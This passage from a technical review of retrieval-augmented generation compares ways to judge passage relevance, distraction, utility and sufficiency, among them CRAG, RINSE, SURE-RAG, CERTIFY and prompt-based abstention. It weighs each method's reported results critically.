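The 78.1% covers only the questions for which the evaluator found a good passage, while the baseline's 51.4% covers every question. Yalavarthi calls the difference a 26.7-point improvement, but a fair comparison would need the baseline's accuracy on the same 754 questions. The type of question also affects the other two rows. "Ambiguous" was the most common verdict for questions about authors, composers, directors and genres, which are hard to guess. Countries are easier to guess, and with all passages discarded, Phi-3-mini got 73% of country questions right and none of the questions about authors, composers or directors.

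Adding Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions to 23.0%. Those roughly 14 additional correct answers should have raised overall accuracy by about one point, but it fell to 53.2%. Yalavarthi doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The evaluator's weakness is clearest on religion questions. It usually gave the verdict "correct", but the system answered only two of the 40 questions (5.0%) correctly. This is probably because, in the training data, a passage from a person's Wikipedia page was labeled relevant whether or not it mentioned the person's religion.

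Yalavarthi also examined nine cases with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word-piece raises or lowers a model's score. For "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" and Feilden's Wikipedia article, "Henry" added 0.150 to the score and "occupation" added 0.109. With a passage about mitochondria instead, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mostly matches names and does not judge meaning. Nine cases is a small sample, and the mitochondria passage has both the wrong name and the wrong meaning, so it can't show which of the two the evaluator responds to. A passage that gives Feilden's birthplace but not his occupation would be a better test. The religion questions are close to such a test, and they support Yalavarthi's conclusion.

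The evaluator also transferred badly to science questions. On the multiple-choice dataset ARC-Challenge, it returned "ambiguous" for 88.3% of questions. Yalavarthi kept the PopQA thresholds, which leave a wider ambiguous band than the ones Yan and colleagues chose for ARC-Challenge, and this may explain part of the figure. CRAG still reached 85.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the baseline, a difference of about five questions. Phi-3-mini could probably answer most of the questions without retrieval.

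### A general model as the judge

Developers can now skip training and ask a language model to rate each passage. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keeping the search results, the generator and the number of passages in the prompt fixed. A model rated each passage's relevance from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated passages went into the prompt.

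On questions from Cattan and colleagues' conflict dataset, with room for three passages, the ratings raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 56.1% to 63.7% and Llama 3.1 70B's by 11.4 points. With room for ten, nearly every passage fit, and the gains shrank to 1.3 and 2.1 points. The ratings therefore help mainly in selecting which passages to include. Mistral-7B lost 2.1 points with room for five, but averaged over five models, the ratings improved accuracy on all three main datasets.

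Asking for three ratings per passage and averaging them changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by at most 0.6 points but tripled the number of calls. Adding judges that checked passages for consistency and conflict brought no reliable gain either. One rating per passage is a sensible default.

### How much a passage distracts a generator

Relevance ratings barely distinguish between irrelevant passages, though some do far more harm than others. Amiraz and colleagues measure this harm as a passage's "distracting effect", the probability that a generator will answer from an irrelevant passage when it should decline. The score requires only the probability that the generator outputs NO-RESPONSE, so the generator doesn't have to produce any text.

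To check that the score predicts harm, they gave generators the right passage with either a weak distractor (score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). For three of the seven models, the table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with the right passage alone and the points lost when a distractor was added.

| Generator | Accuracy with the right passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
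|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Hard distractors cost the seven models 6 to 11 points even though the right passage was in the prompt.

Amiraz and colleagues then compared eight ways of obtaining distractors. Four used search, and in the other four Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the passages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top irrelevant result from an ordinary search with a reranker (a second model that reorders the results) was the most distracting, or tied for most distracting, on 52% of questions. Among the written passages, the most distracting were those that denied or hedged a wrong answer, such as "Contrary to popular belief, Shanghai Tower is not the tallest building" or "Shanghai Tower may be the tallest". Passages that only covered a related topic were the least distracting.

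The score is hard to use as a filter in a running system because it is high for any passage the generator would answer from, whether the passage is relevant or distracting. The encyclopedia passage about the Burj Khalifa would score as high as a hard distractor. Amiraz and colleagues avoided this problem by first using the known answers to remove relevant passages, but a running system doesn't have those answers.

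The score is more useful for choosing training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions accompanied by hard distractors raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 12.8% to 32.0% when the prompt contained no relevant passage. Training on ordinary search results raised it to 21.0%. When the prompt did contain a relevant passage, the model trained on hard distractors was 2.6 points less accurate than the one trained on ordinary results.

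### Why relevance depends on the generator

One passage in the study wrongly linked the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*, while calling the link a misconception. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Models still broadly agree on which passages are more distracting, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.76 between pairs of models. A ranking therefore transfers to another generator better than a fixed threshold does.

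The benefit of a passage depends on the generator too. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage *d* for a model *L* and a question *q* as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

A passage's utility is the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without any passage. For one question, the utility is 1 if the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it doesn't change whether the answer is right, and −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The Burj Khalifa passage has a utility of 0 for any model that already answers correctly without it, however relevant the passage is.

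Each of the four models tested answered best from the passages that had proved useful to that model. Passages that people had marked as relevant were often second best. LLM judges did not detect these differences. Models answered less well from passages they chose themselves than from passages a stronger model chose, which suggests that the judges were measuring general usefulness.

For small generators, even perfect relevance filtering would leave most of the harm from retrieval in place. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer without retrieval. On these questions, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 51.2 points of accuracy when given ordinary search results and 41.6 points with perfect retrieval. For such a model, deciding whether to retrieve at all may matter more than choosing the passages.

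### Training a predictor of usefulness

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to one particular generator. To make the training data, they had the generator answer each question from one passage at a time and scored the result as

υ = (a + e) / 2

where *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and *e*, between 0 and 1, is an NLI model's estimate of how far the passage supports the answer. A passage that leads to a correct, well-supported answer scores close to 1.

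The formula can give two different tallest-building passages nearly the same score. If the generator copies "Shanghai Tower" from the blog, the answer is wrong but fully supported, so υ is about 0.5. If it reads the Merdeka passage and answers "Burj Khalifa" from memory, the answer is right but unsupported, and υ is also about 0.5. Training partly corrects for this, because one part of the loss teaches the predictor to rank passages by υ and the other teaches it to predict *a* alone.

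At answer time, the predictor scores each passage, and the highest score estimates whether the generator will answer correctly. Across three generators and six question sets, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.70 to 0.86. A strong competing method asks the generator whether its own answer is true, using ten sampled answers and 20 worked examples. On questions about things that don't exist, the predictor scored 0.80 to 0.82 and the competing method 0.62 to 0.68. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the competing method did clearly better, scoring 0.88 to the predictor's 0.78.

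The scores also helped choose passages. Given ten passages, Gemma 2 9B reached 67% accuracy whether they were in the predictor's order or the search engine's. Given only the top five, three or one, it was more accurate with the predictor's choices.

When the ranking part of the training used only the NLI score, average AUROC fell by about 0.08 for all three generators. The generator's own successes and failures therefore provide information that a general measure of support does not. However, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each generator and question set, so a developer who changes the generator would probably have to retrain the predictor.

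### Reading relevance from early layers

A generator's internal activations also carry a relevance signal. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, use it in a method called Early Noise Dropping, which has three steps:

1. Split the input into chunks, attach the question to each, and run the chunks in parallel through the first 13 layers of the generator.
2. Score each chunk with a linear probe that reads the activations at the last word-piece, and keep the top 30%.
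3. Join the remaining chunks and run the whole generator on them as usual.

The probe is a logistic regression trained on 1,000 questions per dataset. Slobodkin and colleagues read answerability from the final layer, but here the signal was already strong between layers 10 and 15 in both Llama 3 8B (32 layers) and Llama 3 70B (80 layers).

Two controls suggest that the signal is real. When Jin and colleagues replaced the trained generator with a randomly initialised one, the probe's F1 fell from 0.86–0.99 to 0.60–0.71. When they left the question out of the prompt, the probe ranked the right chunk in the top 30% in only 25% to 36% of cases, about as often as random selection would. The probe therefore compares the chunk with the question and does not just recognise a style of writing.

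Recall here is the share of answer-bearing chunks kept after filtering. It was 0.92 to 1.00 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and about 0.9, with some instability, when a probe was trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA or the other way round. If only one chunk contains the answer, a recall of 0.9 means that the generator doesn't receive it for one question in ten.

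Filtering chunks with the probe improved answers substantially only on an artificial task, in which the model had to find a password among near-identical descriptions. At the hardest level, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 7% to 68%, while asking the same model to judge each chunk reached only 20%. This simpler method beat the probe for the other two generators at that level, however. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the change in F1 ranged from −4.2 to +3.7 points, and F1 improved in five of nine comparisons. The largest loss was for Mistral on easy questions, where the probe had kept nearly every chunk containing the answer, so dropping other text can also hurt.

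Early Noise Dropping saves time when the input is long or the generator is large. It cut Llama 3 8B's time from 6.2 to 3.1 seconds with 32,000 word-pieces, but raised it from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds with 4,000. For Llama 3 70B, it cut the time from 6.4 to 5.0 seconds even with 4,000. The five chunks that Zahweh and colleagues pass to their generator are much shorter than 4,000 word-pieces.

### Cutting the list where the scores drop

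Many systems already run a cross-encoder to rerank passages, and its scores can also decide how many to keep. Zahweh and colleagues look for a sharp drop between neighbouring scores. They sort the scores from highest, *s*₁, to lowest, *s*ₙ, and rescale them so that the best passage gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

s̃ᵢ = (sᵢ − sₙ) / (s₁ − sₙ)

The relative drop after passage *i* is then

δᵢ = 1 − s̃ᵢ₊₁ / s̃ᵢ

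The system cuts the list at the first drop larger than a threshold θ, but always keeps between two and ten passages.

Suppose five passages score 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.94, 0.50, 0.17 and 0, and the relative drops between consecutive passages are 0.06, 0.47, 0.67 and 1. With θ = 0.7, the original setting, the first large enough drop comes after the fourth passage, so the system keeps four. With θ = 0.1, it keeps two. After rescaling, the scores no longer show how good the passages are overall. If all five were off topic, the best of them would still get 1, and the system would keep at least two.

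Zahweh and colleagues tested the rule on 97 search queries, each with 20 reranked passages. At the original threshold, the rule found no sharp drop among the first ten passages for 84 of the queries, so it kept all ten. Context F1, which is F1 applied to the choice of passages to keep, was 0.57 at that threshold, about the same as the 0.56 from always keeping five.

They recalibrated θ on each year's queries, got 0.1 both times, and tested it on the other year's queries. Context F1 rose to 0.64, compared with 0.73 with the best possible cutoff for each query. The rule kept an average of 7.2 passages per query, of which 2.8 were irrelevant. A fixed length chosen the same way kept 4.7 irrelevant passages per query.

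The improvement did not carry over to answer accuracy. In the PDF test, the recalibrated rule gave 52.4% accuracy and always keeping five passages gave 54.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The original threshold did better, at 57.8%, but only because it kept 8.8 chunks on average and so gave the generator more text. The cross-encoder's ranking was a larger problem than the cutoff. The chunk with the answer was among the top five for 89.0% of questions in the original embedding order, but for only 76.8% after the cross-encoder reordered the chunks.

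## Judging whether the passages together can answer the question

A relevance classifier can accept every passage and still leave the generator without an answer. For the question "Who designed the world's tallest building?", a passage that names the Burj Khalifa as the tallest building is relevant, and so is one about its lifts, but neither names the designer. Conversely, two passages that look incomplete alone can answer a question together. A sufficiency check therefore makes one decision about whether the whole set of passages can answer the question.

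### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context (all the retrieved text) sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. Their examples, along with one from the tallest-building case, show how this definition applies to difficult cases.

| Case | Question and context | Sufficient? |
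|---|---|---|
| Several steps, one missing | Where was Bob born? "Bob's mother was born in New York." | No |
| Several steps, all present | The context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. | Yes |
| Ambiguous question | What sport does Mia play? Mia from New York plays basketball, and Mia from California plays volleyball. | Yes, because the context answers both readings |
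| Two plausible answers | What country does Ali live in? "Ali lives in Paris." | No, because Paris could be in France or Texas |
| Two plausible answers, one ruled out | The context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. | Yes |
| False answer | What is the tallest building in the world? "Shanghai Tower is the tallest." | Yes |

Joren and colleagues also count contradictory contexts as insufficient, so adding a true passage to a false one can make a sufficient set insufficient. The Shanghai and Burj Khalifa passages are each sufficient alone, but together they are insufficient unless something shows which to believe. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) avoids this by treating conflicting answers as a separate reason not to answer, so adding passages never makes a set insufficient.

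Some researchers instead define sufficiency by whether the model answers correctly. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measure it as the probability that a particular model answers correctly given the question and passages. To build training labels, *TRIO* (2026) has the generator write 16 answers, then labels the context sufficient if all 16 are right and insufficient if all 16 are wrong. By this standard, the Merdeka passage is sufficient for any model that can recall the Burj Khalifa from its training.

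The success-based definition is useful for deciding whether to answer. Li, Shung and Stadie trained models to predict their own success before answering, using the same questions with different amounts of evidence. This cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60%. But the definition doesn't distinguish between having sufficient passages and being able to answer without them, so a high predicted chance of success doesn't show that the documents support the answer. This matters if readers expect to find the answer there. Each new generator also needs new labels.

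### Labelling sufficiency with a language model

Joren and colleagues posted their study in 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025. They hand-labelled 115 deliberately hard pairs of questions and contexts. The contexts often named the right entity but lacked the answer. They then compared five ways of predicting the labels.

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
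|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Search for the correct answer in the text | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

The prompt instructs Gemini to list the smaller questions it needs to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and to answer each one before giving a label. An accuracy of 93% on 115 cases means eight mistakes, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%.

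The entailment model checks whether the context supports the dataset's answer. It misses contexts that support a different plausible answer, such as a passage about another person of the same name. Neither this model nor the text search can run before generation, because both need the correct answer.

FLAMe splits the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (word-pieces) and accepts it if any single chunk is enough to answer the question. This rule will probably reject a context when the facts needed for the answer are spread across chunks. The label definitions in the FLAMe prompt are reversed in the paper's appendix, so developers who copy the prompt would need to correct them.

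Joren and colleagues used Gemini to label whether the context was sufficient for questions from three standard sets. It labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps to answer, even though the researchers had sampled only from its "answerable" part. Some of Gemini's labels may be wrong, but a benchmark's own label is not a reliable guide to whether a context is sufficient.

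### When models answer correctly anyway

Leading models answered 35% to 62% of insufficient cases correctly, but this result depends on Gemini's labels. On the insufficient cases among the 115 labelled by people, five models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. One likely reason for the lower scores is that Gemini wrongly labelled some sufficient contexts as insufficient. Another is that the researchers had picked questions for this set that depend on the context, so the models' memory helped less.

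They attribute most of the correct answers to the model's memory. Others come from yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, or from contexts that supply one missing fact when the model has memorized the rest.

To keep more of these answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. They trained a logistic regression, which in general form is

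P(answer is wrong) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · confidence + b₂ · sufficient)

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0 and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose b₀ = 1.5, b₁ = −3 and b₂ = −1. With a confidence of 0.6, the predicted chance of a wrong answer is 21% if the context is sufficient and 43% if it isn't. A system that abstains above 30% would answer in the first case only.

Combining the sufficiency label with the confidence score raised accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10% over confidence alone. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10% on HotpotQA, a set of mostly two-step questions, when it answered only the highest-scoring questions. On MuSiQue it gained nothing, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so its confidence alone predicted most of its errors. The confidence score requires a draft answer, so only the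 sufficiency check runs before generation.

Training the generator to abstain worked badly. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on data in which they had replaced the answer with "I don't know" in some examples with insufficient context. On MuSiQue, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Detecting the gap before generation

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of sufficiency detectors. Chen, Hua and Xiao first tested whether a detector is necessary by telling 12 generators to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The generators still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and they refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones.

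Their detector, RINSE, reads only the question and passages and writes no text. It adds up the scores of three components, or "readers":

- **Content coverage** cuts the question into overlapping windows of four word-pieces and finds the passage that best matches each window. It compares them by shared words, with more weight on rare ones, and with a small reranker. For the question about the building's designer, the passages on height and lifts should match the "tallest building" windows well and the "designed" window badly.
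- **Answer span** uses a small reading-comprehension model to pick the stretch of text most likely to be an answer. Its score is the margin by which the model prefers that text to its "no answer" option, and RINSE keeps the largest margin in the set.
- **Cross-passage evidence** comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that reads the question and the five best-ranked passages together. RINSE scores the model's internal activations by how far they point in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient sets in training. This is a form of probe.

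The readers' raw scores have different scales and tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE corrects both before adding them:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ (hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ) / σᵣ

Here *h*ᵣ is the raw score from reader *r* for question *q* and passages *E*, and *c*ᵣ is the part of that score predicted by the number of passages. The mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores, *h*ᵣ − *c*ᵣ, in training are μᵣ and σᵣ. For example, a reader with a raw score of 2.0, *c* = 0.6, μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5 contributes (2.0 − 0.6 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 2. The three readers have equal weight.

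Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of sufficient and insufficient versions of the same example. The insufficient version omits a needed passage, replaces it with a distractor, or keeps it but changes the question to a related one the passage can't answer. **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the sufficient version gets the higher score. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5.

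The closest competing method was Joren and colleagues' prompt, run on GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model treated as the frontier reference. This took one call for each of 74,841 records, each consisting of a question and its passages. The table shows results on six datasets.

| Detector | Average | Weakest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 |
| Sufficiency prompt, GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.676 |
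| Self-RAG's relevance scorer | 0.746 | 0.644 |
| Short yes-or-no prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.664 | 0.500 |
| CRAG's evaluator | 0.632 | 0.549 |
| Sufficiency prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.540 | 0.514 |

Self-RAG and CRAG grade each passage separately, and Chen and colleagues used the best grade as the score for the set. This works for questions that one passage can answer, but it doesn't detect when the question needs a second fact that the passages lack.

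The small model's results depended heavily on the method used to get its judgment. Qwen2.5-1.5B barely beat guessing when it had to reason through the long prompt and write a label, but it did better when the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a short prompt. RINSE's cross-passage reader, which uses the same model's activations, scored 0.744 on its own.

Comparing RINSE with GPT-6 Luna needs more care because Luna answers yes or no, while RINSE gives a graded score. Luna gave both sets the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. For a yes-or-no judge, pairwise accuracy is the average of the share of sufficient sets it accepts and the share of insufficient sets it rejects. Luna's 0.784 therefore means it was right about 78% of the time. That is well below Gemini's 93% on the 115 cases, so this test is probably much harder. RINSE's 0.837 can't be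 read the same way because it measures how well RINSE ranks two versions of one example, whereas a working system has to judge a single set against a fixed threshold.

The benefit was modest when Chen and colleagues put RINSE, with a threshold, in front of the 12 generators. The share of insufficient cases that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share for sufficient cases also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. They didn't test Luna in this role.

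Some of RINSE's lead also comes from features of the test. In IIRC, a dataset of questions whose source text is often incomplete, sufficient sets tend to contain more passages, so counting the passages gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.891, compared with 0.926 for RINSE. On the IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and Luna 0.774. RINSE kept its lead in similar checks on HotpotQA (0.776 against 0.709) and MuSiQue (0.835 against 0.730).

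The results on real search output are probably the best guide to ordinary use. Chen and colleagues ran a keyword search and an embedding search for the same questions and kept 3,149 cases in which only one of the two returned all the passages needed. RINSE picked the right set with a pairwise accuracy of 0.813, about the same as the commercial judge Luna at 0.800 and higher than Self-RAG at 0.674. RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

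RINSE has two clear weaknesses. On SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote unanswerable questions to resemble the passage, it scored 0.684, below Self-RAG (0.752) and Luna (0.799). It also gets worse as the set of passages grows. Adding the same 20 unrelated passages to both halves of each pair lowered its average from 0.847 to 0.804 and its IIRC score from 0.925 to 0.790.

Checking a draft answer is no substitute for checking the passages. On a dataset of invented news events, which no model could have memorised, four methods that judged a draft answer scored only 0.503 to 0.520 because the generator stayed confident in answers that the passages didn't support. RINSE scored 0.773, although its answer-span reader did no better than guessing because the articles still contained plausible answers after the researchers removed the needed fact.

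### Why the maximum and the mean both fail

Another approach is to score each passage against a draft answer and then combine the scores, which is the difficult part. In *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), a cross-encoder reads the question, one claim from the draft and one passage, and outputs the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral.

Suppose the draft answer to "Who designed the world's tallest building?" is "Adrian Smith", which is correct. One passage identifies the Burj Khalifa as the tallest building, another names Smith as its designer, and the other three are off topic. The scores below are invented for illustration.

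| | Both facts present | Only the designer passage present |
|---|---|---|
| Support scores | 0.80, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Right label | Supported | Insufficient |

The maximum is the same in both columns, so a system that uses it would answer without evidence that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building. The mean falls, but it is low even when both facts are present, because the three off-topic passages lower it. "Neutral" would have the highest average, so the system would reject a sufficient set. Averaging would also hide a single passage that clearly refutes the draft if the others were neutral.

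SURE-RAG passes several summaries of the scores to a logistic regression, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation, the average neutrality and the amount of disagreement. The regression outputs a label of "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The system answers only if the label is "supported" and the probability, minus a penalty for uncertainty, is above a threshold. It still never scores two passages together, so two passages that both name the designer could look much like two that each supply a different fact.

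Qiu and colleagues built a test set of 4,026 cases from HotpotQA with five evidence conditions.

| Condition | What the detector receives | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the required facts, plus distractors | Supported |
| Partial | At least one required fact missing | Insufficient |
| Hard-insufficient | On-topic passages that lack the needed link | Insufficient |
| Irrelevant | Distractors only | Insufficient |
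| Natural refutation | The original facts, with an altered draft answer | Refuted |

The measure is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. SURE-RAG scored 0.9075 with calibrated probabilities and 0.8951 without calibration. Using the mean gave 0.6516, using the maximum gave 0.5948, and GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.7284 on a matched sample. A baseline that counted only shared words scored 0.6101, higher than using the maximum, so part of the test can be solved without understanding the passages.

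The 0.9075 also depends on retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the test. Without them, the uncalibrated macro-F1 fell from 0.8951 to 0.8370, below the 0.8888 of an ordinary cross-encoder that read the question, the draft and all the passages at once. A developer without such scores would probably do better with the simpler model, although its decisions are harder to inspect. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, GPT-4o detected unsafe answers far better than SURE-RAG, with an F1 of 0.739 against 0.334.

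SURE-RAG needs a draft answer, so the generator must run once before the check. SURE-RAG can stop a bad answer from reaching the reader but, unlike RINSE, can't prevent the generator from running unnecessarily.

### Finding out which fact is missing

An "insufficient" label alone doesn't indicate what to search for next. Jain and Garimella (2026) found in *Knowing What's Missing* that having a model justify its claims about missing information also made its sufficiency judgments more accurate.

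*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the missing information to direct the search. For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", a first search may show only that Chris Columbus directed the film. The judge, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, should then report that the passages are insufficient and that Columbus's country of birth is missing. The system adds this to the next query. A second model picks useful sentences from the new documents, and the judge reads only those. On HotpotQA, the full system gave exactly the right answer to 43.3% of questions, compared with 27.5% without the judge.

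The judge errs on the side of caution. On HotpotQA, Li, Zou and colleagues report 6.44% false positives, where the judge accepted an insufficient set of passages, and 31.60% false negatives, where it rejected a sufficient one. The caption of their chart describes these values as percentages of all questions. If so, the judge rejected more than 31.60% of the sufficient sets, since only some sets were sufficient.

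However, some of those rejections may have been right. The researchers counted a set as sufficient if the system had retrieved every required document, but the judge saw only the extracted sentences. If the extraction step had dropped the key sentence, the judge was right to ask for more. A wrong rejection also does fairly little harm in this design, because it leads to another search, and the system answers after four rounds anyway.

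Zhang and Sun replace the overall judgment with a checklist. Their system, CERTIFY, has a language model split the question into required facts, such as "Which building is the tallest?" followed by "Who designed it?" It searches for each fact separately and has the model check whether a passage states it. A fixed rule then decides whether the facts found are enough to derive the answer. For example, determining which of two films came out first requires both release dates.

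To test this, Zhang and Sun paired each question with an unanswerable version by deleting a deciding fact from the document collection. Given the same evidence, the fixed rule was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prompt of Joren and colleagues. The checklist also helped the generator, which was right 80.0% of the time when it received only the passages on the checklist and the reasoning that linked them, compared with 56.7% when it received everything retrieved. When CERTIFY abstained on an unanswerable version, it identified the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases where Zhang and Sun could trace that fact.

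The fixed rule needs no model call, but the steps before it do. CERTIFY made 17 to 22 model calls per question on the two main datasets, so it is better suited to multi-step research questions than to a chat assistant that must reply immediately.

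## Reading answerability and conflict from the generating model itself

Even detectors that need far fewer model calls than CERTIFY add a component beside the generator. Because the generator has to read the passages anyway, a developer can also try to use it to detect conflicting or irrelevant ones. Instructing the model to abstain adds no calls, and comparing its answers with and without the passages adds one. A probe on the model's activations takes almost no computation and can give a score before the model starts to answer, but it needs access to the model's internals.

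### Instructing the model to abstain

Adding one line to the prompt can make a model much better at recognising unanswerable questions. Slobodkin and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that also told the model what to reply if the passage lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, the 11-billion-parameter model Flan-T5 had an F1 of only 5.7 for recognising unanswerable questions with the ordinary prompt, because it nearly always answered. The extra line raised this to 85.6, but it lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models and datasets they tried.

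Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether such an instruction also protects against a passage that is wrong. The study, from August 2026, gives a model the same question with four different sets of five passages:

- **supportive**: only passages that contain the answer, repeated to fill the five places, since most questions have just one or two;
- **degraded**: three places with the answer and two distracting passages;
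- **missing**: five distracting passages;
- **misleading**: four distracting passages and one passage in which a program has replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as one person's name with another's.

The model should answer when the set is supportive or degraded and abstain when it is missing or misleading. Setiawan ran three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The program found a usable replacement for 532 of the questions. The table compares five policies. Its first three columns of figures give the share of questions answered, averaged over models and question sets. The last column gives the share of correct answers lost, counting only questions the model answers correctly from supportive passages under the plain abstention instruction.

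| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the information is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the answer from memory against the passages with NLI | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

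The plain instruction worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing but mostly failed when there was a misleading passage. Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the Natural Questions items with missing answers, but it answered 74.3% of those with a misleading passage. Reasoning about sufficiency first did not change the 74.3% rate. Across all three models, 63% of the answers given under the plain instruction repeated the planted name, and 3% were correct.

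The instruction fails because the false Shanghai passage is sufficient by the definition of Joren and colleagues, so a model that replies "Shanghai Tower" has followed the instruction. Setiawan's prompts also told the models to use only the provided context, so the study doesn't show what an instruction to look for errors would achieve. Such an instruction would probably have achieved little here. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, and the four other passages never contained the answer, so the models usually had nothing to check the planted name against. The study did not include larger models, which know more.

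The models abstained more often on misleading HotpotQA items (81.7%) than on misleading Natural Questions items (52.4%). Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the chain of facts in a multi-step question, and that a model may detect this inconsistency. Some swaps were also clumsy, such as one passage in which Indonesia fought "Samuel Adams Brewery" instead of the Dutch Empire. In an audit of 200 swaps, 13% were broken in this way, and excluding them did not change the result.

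### When the passages hold part of the answer

The near-perfect figure for missing answers is hard to reconcile with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose 12 generators answered many insufficient cases despite a similar instruction. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed every passage with the answer, while many of the insufficient sets of Chen and colleagues still contained some of the facts needed.

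Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested models on partial evidence. In November 2026 they asked questions such as "What disease does lovastatin treat?", where the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia but the text mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. The equivalent in the tallest-building example would be a passage that says only that the world's tallest building is in Dubai. Each question offered five diseases, mostly close relatives of the right one, and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The table compares texts that name only the family with texts that name neither the disease nor its family.

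| Model | Abstained, neither named | Abstained, family named | Wrong, neither named | Wrong, family named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 26.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 24.4% | 44.7% |

Qwen abstained 28.5 points less often when the text named the family, and more than half of the extra answers were wrong. However, the two kinds of text were paired with different questions, which explains nearly all of the gap for Qwen. With no text at all, Qwen already abstained on 32.1% of the family questions and 59.4% of the others, and reading the text raised both figures by about the same amount. Correcting for this leaves a difference of only 1.1 points for Qwen and 13.8 points averaged over the three models.

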